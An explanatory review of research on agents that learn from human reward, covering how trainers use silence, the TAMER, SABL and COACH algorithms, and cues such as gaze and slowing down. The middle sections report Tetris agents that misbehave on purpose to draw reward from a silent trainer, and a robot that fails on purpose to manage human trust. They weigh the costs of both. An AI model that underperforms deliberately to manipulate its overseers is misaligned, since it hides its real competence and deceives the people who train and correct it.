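Fifteen of the 18 people also gave object rewards to the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what Sophie should pick up next. An agent that credits every reward to something it has already done, as a TAMER agent does, will strengthen the wrong action, so even an active and attentive trainer can mislead it.

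In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues asked whether people reward an agent differently when they know they are teaching it. Some of the researchers predicted that teachers would give much less reward once the agent played fairly well, in which case a designer might have to trick people into thinking the agent wasn't learning. Others thought that teachers would be more engaged and would give more reward.

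The researchers had undergraduates at the University of Texas watch a TAMER agent play Tetris and judge each placement while the agent was placing the next piece. Repeated presses of the approval or disapproval key added up to a maximum of 4 in either direction. The researchers counted responses in blocks of 80 time steps and tested the agent's offline performance after each block. They told 27 people that the agent was learning from them and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording, but the agent learned from both groups.

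The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave reward or in how well their agents played. To check whether the groups were alike, Knox and colleagues also calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well "no difference" and a range of possible differences predict the data. "No difference" predicted the data better, by 4.67 to 1 for the frequency of reward and by 4.28 to 1 for performance. Researchers usually count a ratio above 3 as substantial evidence. This evidence is stronger against a large difference than against a small one.

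The instructions may also have hidden an effect, because they told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or a bad move. That comes close to asking for a judgement on every move, and people in both groups responded often. In a companion experiment on agents that act worse when reward becomes scarce, the researchers changed the wording to "if you feel it is necessary", and people who trained an ordinary agent gave less reward than the teachers in the first experiment. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two wordings, but the comparison suggests that the wording of one instruction can matter more than whether someone believes she is teaching. The analysis also left out two people who never responded and two who stopped before 720 time steps, so it describes only people who kept training.

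### Why reward declines

A drop in the number of rewards has at least five possible explanations. The trainer may be tired and find judging an effort, or she may be able to continue but bored. She may be satisfied with the agent's performance, or think that her rewards no longer make a difference. She may also be following a teaching strategy that calls for less reward as the agent improves.

Counting rewards cannot separate these explanations, but an experimenter could change one thing at a time and see whether the reward comes back:

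| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Give her a rest and keep everything else the same | Reward returns, and her judgements are faster and more accurate than before the rest |
| Boredom | Give her a new task without a rest | Reward returns at once |
| Satisfaction | Swap in an earlier, worse copy of the agent | Reward returns once she notices the worse play |
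| Belief that reward has no effect | Make the agent react visibly to every key press | Reward returns although the agent plays no better |
| Teaching strategy | Slip single mistakes into otherwise good play | She punishes each mistake promptly and stays silent about the rest |

These tests are imperfect. For instance, a bored trainer may start paying attention again when the agent suddenly plays badly, so an experimenter would want to run several of the tests on the same people in random order.

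Some of these explanations have better evidence than others. Sophie's trainers gave up object rewards because they saw no effect. Most of Knox and Stone's first Tetris trainers said they stopped because they didn't think they could improve the agent, but they might have meant that it already played well or that it played badly and wouldn't improve. Isbell and colleagues expected users to lose interest unless training visibly changed Cobot's behaviour. Partly for this reason, they kept its description of its situation small so that it would learn quickly.

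There is much less direct evidence for fatigue. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list it as a problem for designers and report that the quantity and quality of reward fall over time. But by lower quality they mean less positive reward, which isn't worse feedback if the agent no longer needs the praise. None of the three studies above measured fatigue separately from reward, for example by timing people's reactions or having them judge actions with known answers. Fatigue is also unlikely to explain why Cobot's users gave less reward over time, because Cobot acted only once every few minutes and users could leave the room whenever they wanted.

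*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) classifies the teaching strategies in 227 training sessions by which actions the trainer responded to. In 125 sessions, trainers responded to most correct actions but did not respond to most wrong ones. In 93, they responded to most actions of both kinds. They responded mainly to wrong actions in only 6 sessions, and rarely responded to anything in 3.

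A trainer who used the most common strategy throughout would give reward more often as the agent improved. For example, a trainer might praise 90 per cent of correct actions and punish 10 per cent of wrong ones. She would respond to 34 per cent of the agent's actions when it is right 30 per cent of the time, and to 82 per cent when it is right 90 per cent of the time. Only a trainer who mainly punishes would respond less often as the agent improved, and such trainers were rare. If strategy explains the usual decline in reward, most trainers must be changing their strategy during training.

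### Three ways to treat silence

An agent can skip the time steps without reward, score them as zero or count them as approval, and the best choice depends on the trainer. TAMER skips them, as did the version in Li and colleagues' engagement studies. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, reports that Cobot scored them as zero.

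The agent with two actions from the earlier TAMER example shows the difference. Its predicted reward is 0.2 for the action the trainer wants and 0.3 for the one she doesn't want, and its step size is 0.2. It starts with the unwanted action. Suppose she is the kind of trainer who praises good actions and says nothing about bad ones:

- If the agent skips silent steps, the prediction stays at 0.3. The agent repeats the unwanted action indefinitely, and she never gets a chance to praise the other one.
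- If it scores silence as zero, the prediction falls by a fifth each time, from 0.3 to 0.24 and then to 0.192. That is below 0.2, so the agent switches after two silent steps and she can start praising.
- If it counts silence as +1, the prediction rises to 0.44 and keeps rising, and the agent becomes more and more committed to the unwanted action.

Scoring silence as zero works best for this trainer. Suppose instead that she has punished the unwanted action once, praised the wanted one twice, and left. The predictions are 0.488 for the wanted action and 0.04 for the other. An agent that skips silent steps keeps choosing the wanted action. If the agent scores silence as zero, the higher prediction falls by a fifth at every step and reaches 0.034 after 12 steps. That is below 0.04, so the agent goes back to the action she punished. It then alternates between the two actions while both predictions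 shrink towards zero.

Counting silence as approval suits a trainer who gives feedback only when something is wrong, but it is risky if she leaves early. Ten silent steps would raise the agent's prediction for the unwanted action from 0.3 to 0.92. When she returned, she would have to punish that action three times to make the agent switch, whereas one punishment would have been enough before she left.

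A trainer who leaves therefore does a TAMER agent fairly little harm. The agent keeps what it has learned, including any mistakes, and stops improving. But it learns nothing from a trainer's deliberate silence, which more than half of Loftin and colleagues' trainers seem to have used.

### Inferring what a trainer's silence means

An agent could do better by working out how its particular trainer uses silence. Loftin and colleagues model a trainer who first judges whether an action is right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. She then decides whether to respond. If she has judged the action right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. If she has judged it wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is then

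P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Take a trainer with an error rate of 0.1 who stays silent after 80 per cent of the actions she judges right and 20 per cent of those she judges wrong. The probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 after a right action, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 after a wrong one. If the agent starts out giving the action an even chance of being right, Bayes' rule puts its belief after one silence at

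0.5 × 0.74 / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26) = 0.74

and after three silences in response to the same action at

0.74³ / (0.74³ + 0.26³) ≈ 0.96

This trainer mostly punishes, which is rare. If we swap her two silence rates, she becomes a trainer who mostly praises, and the same three silences lower the agent's belief to about 0.04. If she is equally likely to be silent after either judgement, silence is uninformative and the belief stays at 0.5.

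Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on this model. In SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), the designer supplies the two silence rates. I-SABL (Inferring SABL) estimates them from the session so far. Once explicit rewards and punishments have indicated the right action in some situations, I-SABL can infer whether the trainer's silences in those situations tend to follow right actions or wrong ones.

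The researchers tested the algorithms by having people train an animated dog to chase rats out of a corn field. A rat came every two seconds from one of twelve places, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run in. In the first experiment, SABL dogs learned the correct response to all twelve places in 53 per cent of sessions. Dogs that averaged rewards as numbers did so in 17 per cent of sessions if they skipped silent steps and in 19 per cent if they scored them as zero. The researchers had set both of SABL's silence rates to 0.1, which makes silence uninformative, so SABL's advantage over the dogs that skipped silent steps must have come from the way it used explicit responses rather than from reading silence.

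The second experiment is a better test, because it compared SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL dogs learned all twelve responses in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL dogs in 23 per cent (p < 0.01). The two algorithms took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the responses right. I-SABL did better only later, as Loftin and colleagues expected, because it needs some explicit rewards before it can interpret silence. They recruited 43 people from dog-training forums, and 26 finished training at least one dog. Dog trainers were more likely than others to praise and withhold praise, a habit that I-SABL can learn from, so the gain might be smaller with other people.

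The model does not account for the possibility that the trainer has left the room. Once she has left, she gives no feedback whether the agent's actions are right or wrong, so the agent's belief should not change. In the example, it still rises to 0.96 after three steps without feedback.

A designer could add the missing possibility that the trainer has left. If there is an even chance that she left just before the three silences, the probability of those silences is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.74³ ≈ 0.70 if the action is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.26³ ≈ 0.51 if it is wrong. The agent's belief that the action is right is then only 0.58. Further silence lowers this belief, to 0.51 after ten silent steps, because by then the trainer has almost certainly gone. A sensor that detected whether anyone was at the screen would help this agent more than any amount of further silence.

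### Praise that fades because the agent has improved

Loftin's model and TAMER both assume that a trainer judges an action by a standard that doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) doubted this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They note that trainers gave less and less feedback in several earlier studies, including those of Cobot and of Knox and colleagues' Tetris agents. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could a habit of judging each action against the agent's current policy. A trainer who does this praises a new behavior at first, then stops once the agent does it regularly.

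To find out whether people judge this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing some green ones. They told each person that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a roundabout route that avoided them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers had programmed all the walks in advance, so the dog never learned anything. Its first two walks matched the description the trainer had been given, and on the third every dog took the roundabout route. After each step the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with "do nothing" at zero.

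All the trainers therefore judged the same first step of the third walk, and only their previous experience of the dog differed. Those who had seen a bad dog gave the step a mean of +9.8, those who had seen a good dog gave −10.8, and those who had seen an alright dog gave −18.3. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. The sign of a reward can depend on what the agent did before, and a function Ĥ(s, a) of only the present state and action cannot capture this.

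We can learn less about silence from this experiment, because people had to set the slider after every step. A dog that took the same roundabout route for the third time received the harshest average feedback of all. If people judged an agent purely against its usual behaviour, that dog should have received about zero. These trainers seem to have compared the dog both with its past behaviour and with the shortest route, which they knew it wasn't taking.

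MacGlashan and colleagues describe the comparison with usual behaviour by means of the *advantage function*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the long-term value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes them. Say that the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. An agent that chooses between them at random has a V of 5, so the right action has an advantage of +5. When the agent chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, V is 9 and the advantage has shrunk to +1. When it always chooses correctly, the advantage is zero. The wrong action meanwhile goes from −5 to −9 and then to −10. A trainer who judges like this will praise less and less but will react more strongly to a lapse, whereas a tired trainer would probably react less to both.

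Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats each reward as an estimate of the advantage. A positive reward makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. When the trainer gives no reward, the policy stays the same, so she can gradually stop praising the agent without undoing what it has learned.

TAMER can go wrong when a trainer gives less reward than before, because it learns to predict the size of the reward. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot that had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay still by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added up to a large number, and then taught it to drive forward. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.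 The single reward was much smaller than the total TAMER had learned to predict, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for moving. With COACH, even a small positive reward strengthens the behaviour.

COACH learned five behaviours on this robot in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that had to be built from earlier behaviours. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately let his praise fade. The demonstration therefore shows that COACH can learn from a trainer who uses this strategy, but not how many ordinary trainers use it.

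COACH also can't detect whether a trainer stopped giving feedback because she was satisfied or because she was tired. It chooses actions by probability, so if she stops when the agent is right 70 per cent of the time, the agent will keep making mistakes the other 30 per cent of the time. That is harmless if 70 per cent was good enough for her, but otherwise it is a lasting fault.

### Simulated trainers who skip or err

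Researchers can't easily control how often human trainers respond or how many mistakes they make, so they also simulate trainers. Loftin and colleagues wrote a program that picked a target behaviour at random and rewarded the agent according to their model, with an error rate of 0.2. They varied the two silence rates between 0 and 0.8, and used tasks with 2 to 20 situations and 2 to 4 actions. I-SABL's lead over SABL grew as the silence rates moved away from those of the evenly responsive trainer that SABL assumes. When the simulated trainer responded evenly, I-SABL still compared well with SABL, so estimating the trainer's strategy did little harm to its performance.

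The simulated trainers behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed. They kept to one strategy for the whole session, made their errors independently and never left. The simulation therefore tests whether I-SABL draws the right conclusions from its assumptions, but doesn't show whether people fit those assumptions. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi raise the same concern about Policy Shaping, an earlier method that Griffith and colleagues tested with a simulated trainer. They call for experiments with human users.

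*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) simulates sparse feedback and erroneous feedback separately. The separation makes sense because a wrong reward gives the agent evidence for the wrong conclusion, rather than leaving it with less evidence as a missing reward does.

Loftin's model lets us compare the two kinds of damage. If the trainer's error rate is ε, one positive reward multiplies the odds that the action is right by (1 − ε)/ε, and one punishment divides them by the same amount. The factor is 9 for a trainer who errs 10 per cent of the time and 4 for one who errs 20 per cent of the time. Some of her responses will point the wrong way, so the average progress per response, measured in the logarithm of the odds, is

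(1 − 2ε) × ln((1 − ε)/ε)

This comes to 1.76 at an error rate of 10 per cent, 0.83 at 20 per cent and 0.34 at 30 per cent. Even if the agent knows the trainer's error rate, a trainer who errs 20 per cent of the time has to respond about twice as often as one who errs 10 per cent of the time to teach it as much, and one who errs 30 per cent of the time has to respond about five times as often. If an interface feature doubled the number of rewards but raised the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the agent would learn slightly less.

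## Can an agent draw more reward by changing how it acts?

A trainer decides when to press a key partly by watching the agent, so a change in the agent's behaviour may change how much reward she gives. In the most drastic version of this idea, the agent makes mistakes on purpose when the trainer stops giving feedback. In milder versions, it looks at the objects it might use next or slows down when it is unsure.

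### Playing worse when the trainer falls silent

Knox and colleagues based their second 2012 experiment on the saying "the squeaky wheel gets the grease." They reasoned that if a Tetris agent played worse whenever its trainer responded less, she would start responding more, and the agent would learn better from the extra rewards.

The agent tracked how often she had responded to recent placements. After the first few placements, the calculation comes to

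new frequency = 0.2 × old frequency + 0.8 × r

where r is 1 if she gave the latest placement any reward and 0 if she gave none. A trainer who judges every placement has a frequency of 1. If she lets one pass, it drops to 0.2, and a second silence takes it to 0.04.

Before each placement, the agent ranked all the legal ones by predicted reward and picked five: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one and the worst. It then chose among these five at random, and a lower feedback frequency generally shifted the odds towards the bad ones. Knox and colleagues call this "misbehavior". The rule is so sensitive that a trainer who watches closely but gives no feedback on one decent placement gets nearly the same treatment as one who has left the room.

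Mistakes attract correction whether or not they have anything to do with her silence, because they give her more to punish. Comparing the misbehaving agent with an ordinary one therefore couldn't show whether the timing of the mistakes matters. Knox and colleagues dealt with this by comparing three randomly assigned groups:

- In the *Greedy* group (19 people), the agent always took the placement with the highest predicted reward, as TAMER agents normally do.
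- In the *Reactive* group (30 people), the agent misbehaved when its own trainer responded less.
- In the *Yoked* group (30 people), the agent followed the same rule but used the response record of a matched trainer from the Reactive group. It was as prone to mistakes as the matched agent, at the same points in training, but its own trainer couldn't improve its behaviour by responding more.

If mistakes alone prompt trainers to give more reward, trainers in both the Reactive and Yoked groups should respond more often than those in the Greedy group. If making mistakes in response to a trainer's silence also helps, trainers in the Reactive group should respond most often.

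### What happened to reward and performance

In the full sample, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave reward. Contrary to Knox and colleagues' prediction, the Greedy agents learned to play better than the Reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the Yoked agents (p = 0.024), and the last two did not differ significantly. Both differences remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers tested saved copies that always took the best predicted placement, so the gap reflects what the agents had learned and not the mistakes they made on purpose.

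Knox and colleagues then looked only at successful trainers. Most agents learned Tetris either well or barely at all: in the ninth test, 47 of the 79 cleared more than 100 lines per game and 23 cleared one line at most. A deliberate mistake hardly stands out when an agent already plays badly, so the researchers kept only the people whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines, and ignored the early part of training. This left 16 people in the Greedy group and 10 in each of the others. The Reactive trainers now gave reward more often than the Yoked and Greedy trainers, but even their lead over the Greedy group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

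This smaller comparison is weak evidence because the researchers selected trainers by an outcome that misbehaviour had already affected. In the Greedy group, 16 of 19 trainers (84 per cent) succeeded. Only 10 of the 30 matched pairs remained, since a failure by either member removed both. If the members of a pair succeeded or failed independently, about 58 per cent of the paired trainers succeeded. The paired trainers who remained had managed to train a more difficult agent, and might have given plenty of reward to any agent.

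The selection also favours the Reactive group over the Yoked group. A Reactive trainer who responded often got a better-behaved agent, and so did the Yoked trainer matched with her. If better behaviour helps an agent learn, pairs were more likely to remain after the selection when their Reactive trainer responded often.

Knox and colleagues left nine trainers who hardly responded out of even the full sample: one from the Greedy group, three from the Reactive group and five from the Yoked group. These numbers are too small to show that misbehaviour put anyone off, but an evaluation of a method meant to engage inattentive trainers should include those who stayed inattentive.

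In their introduction, Knox and colleagues call the effect on performance unclear. Li and colleagues later summarised it as lower performance, which is closer to the data. Knox and colleagues conclude that misbehaviour increases reward, but this result is less certain than the drop in performance. They also say they have established the first causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention, which research on schoolchildren had found only as a correlation. A marginal difference in a selected subset is weak evidence for this causal claim.

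It is unclear why the misbehaving agents learned less. One explanation is that they collected judgements on the wrong placements. To play well, an agent has to tell the best placement from the second best, and it gains little from learning which of two poor ones is worse. The linear model may even lose accuracy on good placements when it adjusts its weights to fit bad ones. The other explanation is that frustrated trainers gave less accurate rewards. Knox and colleagues propose testing this by keeping each agent's placements but replacing the trainers' rewards with those from a single fixed function. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the placements would be the cause.

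### Neither exploring nor exploiting

Researchers usually classify a learning agent's actions as *exploiting*, taking the action it currently rates highest, or *exploring*, taking another one to find out whether its ratings are right. Knox and colleagues argue that these two categories don't cover every action once a person is reacting to the agent.

Suppose a Tetris agent predicts a reward of 0.8 for one placement and −0.5 for another. Choosing the first is exploitation, and choosing the second to check the prediction is exploration. But the agent might also choose the second when it has nothing left to learn about that placement, because the mistake will make the trainer look up from her phone. Any information it may pick up is incidental. Knox and colleagues cite an earlier robot, built by Nicolescu and Matarić, that signaled it needed help by repeatedly attempting an action it had failed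 at.

One could still call the bad placement exploitation if the trainer's attention counts as part of the agent's situation. An agent that valued her attention correctly would rate the attention-getting mistake highest and choose it for that reason. Knox and colleagues largely allow for this, since they limit their claim to agents whose value estimates don't account for the trainer.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that plans with a model of how much its human partner trusts it. The robot sometimes fails on purpose to adjust that trust and improve the team's results, because people who trust a machine too much may not step in when it is about to fail badly. It chooses to fail when that action has the highest expected value.

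### Should an agent make mistakes on purpose?

Deliberate mistakes need no screen or speech, so they would work on a robot that has neither. A single mistake now and then could also help an agent tell a satisfied trainer from one who has left, which is a more modest use than the one Knox and colleagues tested.

The obvious cost is the mistakes themselves. A badly placed Tetris piece harms nobody, but a robot that drops a pan to get attention has still dropped the pan. Mistakes also affect how far people trust a robot, though the evidence is mixed:

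- *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that people became less willing to rely on a robot again after repeated errors, even after only two.
- In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a robot that helped people bathe made intentional errors. Ratings of its reliability and competence fell at first, then almost returned to their starting level although the errors continued. The researchers could not explain the recovery, but suggest that people may have seen these errors as less severe than those of a feeding robot in the same study.
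- Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, found that teaching a robot interactively can itself restore trust.

An agent that places pieces well and then suddenly places them badly looks as if it has forgotten what it learned, so forgetting may be the closest comparison. In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues had 60 people each teach a robot to recognise objects over five sessions. When the robot forgot earlier objects, people's trust in it and their view of its competence fell significantly over the sessions.

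A more basic problem is that deliberate mistakes hide what the agent has learned. The trainer relies on its behaviour to decide what to teach next. If she punishes a placement that the agent already rates as the worst available, she spends effort teaching it something it has already learned. She may also switch to another way of teaching. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) reports that people choose between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it did, based on its recent performance, its overall progress and their trust in it. Deliberate mistakes make the agent's performance and progress look worse than they are, and may reduce the trainer's trust.

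Knox and colleagues concluded from their first experiment that honesty is still the best policy, because trainers did no better when the researchers hid from them that they were teaching. They acknowledge that their second experiment is in tension with this conclusion. They write that an agent that can manipulate its trainer should not necessarily do so, and that its designers should weigh the benefit against the trainer's effort. Their own results show little benefit, since the misbehaving agents also learned less. They suggest an agent that calls on the trainer only when it lacks confidence in its own decisions.

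### Looking before acting

An agent can show that it lacks confidence without making a mistake. After their first study with Sophie, the simulated robot in the kitchen game, Thomaz and Breazeal gave trainers a second way to communicate in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*. Trainers could now right-click on an object to send *guidance*, telling the robot what to use next. The robot was also changed to look at objects before it acted.

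At each step the robot finds all the actions whose estimated value is close to the highest. It then turns to the object each action involves and looks at it for one second. If the trainer clicks on an object in the meantime, the robot picks an action that uses it. The robot looks around for longer when it has more options, so the trainer can see how unsure it is and which objects it is considering. As the robot learns, it has fewer close options and speeds up.

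Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, her doctoral thesis of the same title, tested this with people who played the game online. Everyone in the comparison could send rewards and guidance, but only one group's robot used gaze. With gaze, 79 per cent of the guidance came when the robot had three options or fewer, compared with 85 per cent without (p = 0.015). The share that came when it had three or more was 48 per cent with gaze and 36 per cent without (p = 0.027). Both tests were one-tailed. The two categories overlap, because moments with exactly three options count in both, but subtraction separates them:

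| Options the robot was considering | Share of guidance with gaze | Share of guidance without gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three | 52% | 64% |
| Three | 27% | 21% |
| More than three | 21% | 15% |

People who saw the gaze gave a larger share of their guidance when the robot was unsure, but they may not have understood the gaze. The robot without gaze waited equally long before every action, while the one with gaze waited one second for each object it looked at. Trainers therefore had more time to click when there were more options, and might have clicked more even without the gaze. A third group, with the same waits but no gaze, would have separated the two effects. The figures also cover guidance, not reward, and because they are shares of each trainer's total, they don't show whether people gave more guidance or whether the robot learned faster.

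Thomaz also tested nonverbal signals from Leonardo, a physical robot with an expressive face. People taught it the names of three buttons by speaking and pointing, then had it switch them all on. For half of the participants, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes and shrugged when it was confused. For the rest, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point to a button.

The nine people who saw the signals finished in 105 seconds on average, and the other nine took 176 (p = 0.082). The difference was larger in sessions with at least two errors, which took 112 seconds with the signals and 293 without (p = 0.008). Sessions with at most one error were no faster with the signals, taking 90 seconds with them and 82 without. Thomaz explains that people could see from Leonardo's gaze whether it had connected a name with the right button, so they caught misunderstandings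 early. Without the gaze, they had to ask. The study tested spoken instruction, so it supports gaze as a way to catch misunderstandings but doesn't show that gaze draws more reward.

### Slowing down when unsure

In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) studied reward directly. They wanted to focus a tiring trainer's limited effort on the moments when the agent needed it most. Their agent was a virtual dog that had to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". It learned with SABL, which treats rewards and punishments as evidence about what the trainer wants.

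The dog measures its uncertainty by *entropy*,

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that action a is the right one and the sum runs over all the actions. H is 0 when the dog is certain and grows as the probabilities become more even. An S-shaped function turns H into the time per step:

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5))) seconds

A dog that is certain takes a step about every half second. If it gives one direction a 90 per cent chance of being right and another 10 per cent, H is 0.33 and a step takes 0.7 seconds. With two equally likely directions, H is 0.69 and a step takes 1.8 seconds, close to the limit of 2 seconds.

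Sixty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each trained two dogs in three simulated homes. One dog moved at a constant speed, either fast (0.5 seconds per step) or slow (2 seconds), and the other adapted its speed. Training succeeded about equally often with all three kinds of dog. The adaptive dog learned in less time than the slow dog, with no significant difference in steps. It learned in fewer steps than the fast dog, with no significant difference in time.

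People gave the adaptive dog about as many rewards and punishments as the fast dog, although it took fewer steps. They also responded to a larger share of its slow steps than of its fast ones (p < 0.01), as Peng and colleagues had hoped. On most measures the adaptive dog only matched the better of the other two, although Peng and colleagues write that it "dominates" them. It offers a good compromise between time and steps. This matters for a physical robot, because every extra step causes wear and could do damage.

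As with gaze, the effect may come from the extra time alone. Peng and colleagues cite average human response times of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 seconds, so a fast dog has often taken another step before its trainer can respond to the last one. They had no control group whose dog slowed down at random moments, which would have served the same purpose as Knox and colleagues' Yoked group.

Some people were told that the dog's behaviour depended on its confidence. They gave more rewards and punishments than people without the explanation (p < 0.05). Here too, the extra feedback did not bring better learning, as both groups' dogs did about equally well in accuracy, time and steps.

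Of the people with a preference, 73 per cent chose the constant-speed dog over the adaptive one, because they found it easier to predict or control. The adaptive dog was more popular among people who had understood why it changed speed (40 per cent) than among those who hadn't (22 per cent), but with so few people the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). Peng and colleagues measured how efficiently people trained in one short paid session. Over weeks of voluntary training, a dog that annoys its trainer might lose more reward than it gains by changing speed.

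### What a trainer can read from behaviour

More recent work treats hesitation as a signal that designers can shape. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which presents a collection of hesitant robot movements taught by dancers, cites a study in which observers judged a simple robot's uncertainty more reliably when designers had built it into the robot's movements. But hesitation conveys little detail, so a trainer can tell that a slow dog is unsure but not whether it is confused about the chair or the room. According to *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), most existing methods reduce uncertainty to an on-off state, a single probability, a warning of failure or one gesture made for one situation.

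Watching a robot act may not reveal what it has failed to learn either. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave a robot demonstrations without guidance, after seeing how it currently behaved, or after an explanation of what it had not understood. The demonstrations barely differed on the aspect of the task that the robot had missed. In one task, the mean scores were 0.412 without guidance, 0.393 after seeing the behaviour and 0.418 after the explanation, and the second task showed the same pattern. People who had the explanation controlled other aspects of the task less closely while concentrating on the one it named.

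People tend to assume that their feedback always improves an agent. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) addressed this tendency in an online study that compared several side-by-side displays of an agent's behaviour before and after an update. Examples chosen to show a clear contrast helped people judge more accurately whether the agent had improved, and the agents' behaviour also carried over better to new situations.

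## Does showing the agent's uncertainty or performance help?

A trainer can't easily see from an agent's play what it has failed to learn, especially when the agent plays badly on purpose. Li and colleagues tested whether showing this information on screen would help volunteers who trained a Tetris agent online. One group saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about its placements, another saw a chart of the lines it had cleared, and a control group saw no chart. On average, people with either chart trained for longer and gave more reward, but the study did not establish that either chart changed how well the agents learned to play.

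### The two charts

Both charts were bar graphs above the Tetris board, with a pink bar for the present and dark blue bars for the past. On the performance chart, each bar stood for one game and its height showed the number of lines cleared. On the uncertainty chart, each bar stood for one placement, and the axis was labelled only "low" and "high" so that trainers would concentrate on relative changes. The researchers made the charts look alike so that any difference in trainers' behaviour would come from the information and not the design.

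To calculate uncertainty, they assumed that the agent is more certain about a board if it has already received reward on similar boards. The formula uses the three most similar ones:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the present board to the three nearest boards that received reward, starting with the nearest. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two boards on the 46 features.

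Suppose the three distances are 10, 20 and 40. The bar then stands at

0.55 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 = 17.5

Now the trainer presses a key. The present board becomes a rewarded board at distance 0, the boards at 10 and 20 become the second and third nearest, and the one at 40 drops out. The bar falls to

0.55 × 0 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 6

The uncertainty bar falls to 6 whether the trainer approved or disapproved, and whether or not she was right. The formula measures how well her rewards cover the boards the agent meets, which Li and colleagues call data coverage. It ignores the placement the agent has chosen and the reward the agent predicts. If she had approved and disapproved of the same placement on nearly identical boards, the bar would be very low, even though the agent could not predict whether she would approve of that placement again.

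The formula may also exaggerate uncertainty when the stack is tall, because half of the 46 features are squares of the other half. A column's squared height rises by 12 when it grows from 2 blocks to 4, but by 44 when it grows from 10 to 12. Unless the researchers rescaled the features, which they don't mention, two tall boards will usually be further apart than two low ones, even if the right placement is obvious on both tall boards.

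Li and colleagues chose this measure because they expected it to get trainers to give as much reward as possible, and they say they were not trying to find the best measure of uncertainty. The learning algorithm used neither the uncertainty value nor the score, so the charts could affect the agent only through the trainer.

The charts also differed in how quickly they changed after the trainer gave reward. A single key press lowers the uncertainty bar at once, while the performance bar grows only when the agent clears a line. Finishing one bar can take a very long time. An agent needs about 2,500 pieces to clear 1,000 lines, because a full row has 10 blocks and a piece has 4. In all three groups the screen flashed blue or red when the trainer gave reward, but the flash only confirmed that the program had registered the key. The uncertainty bar also seemed to show that the reward had affected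 the agent.

### Seven days of optional training

The researchers recruited 70 people, aged 19 to 63, from more than ten countries through email, Facebook, flyers and posters. At least eight couldn't program. Participants could train their agent as often as they liked for seven days, pause the game, and change how fast the pieces fell. Because they could stop whenever they lost interest, the study is a better test of engagement than a short paid session.

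After exclusions, 51 people remained. The table gives each group's mean engagement as a multiple of the control group's, followed by the mean number of lines its finished agents cleared per game. The p values are for comparisons between each chart's group and the control group.

| Measure | Control | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | 1 | 2.2 (p < 0.02) | 1.3 (p = 0.05) |
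| Time steps | 1 | 5.7 (p < 0.01) | 2.7 (p = 0.076) |
| Rewards (key presses) | 1 | 1.7 (p = 0.03) | 3.9 (p < 0.02) |
| Lines cleared per game | 926.5 | 1,241.8 (p = 0.27) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

The exact size of the increases is uncertain. According to the journal article, the performance group gave "1.7 times more" reward, which could mean either 1.7 or 2.7 times the control group's total. In the 2013 conference paper, Li and colleagues report the same increases as 165 and 390 per cent, which would literally mean 2.65 and 4.9 times the control group's total.

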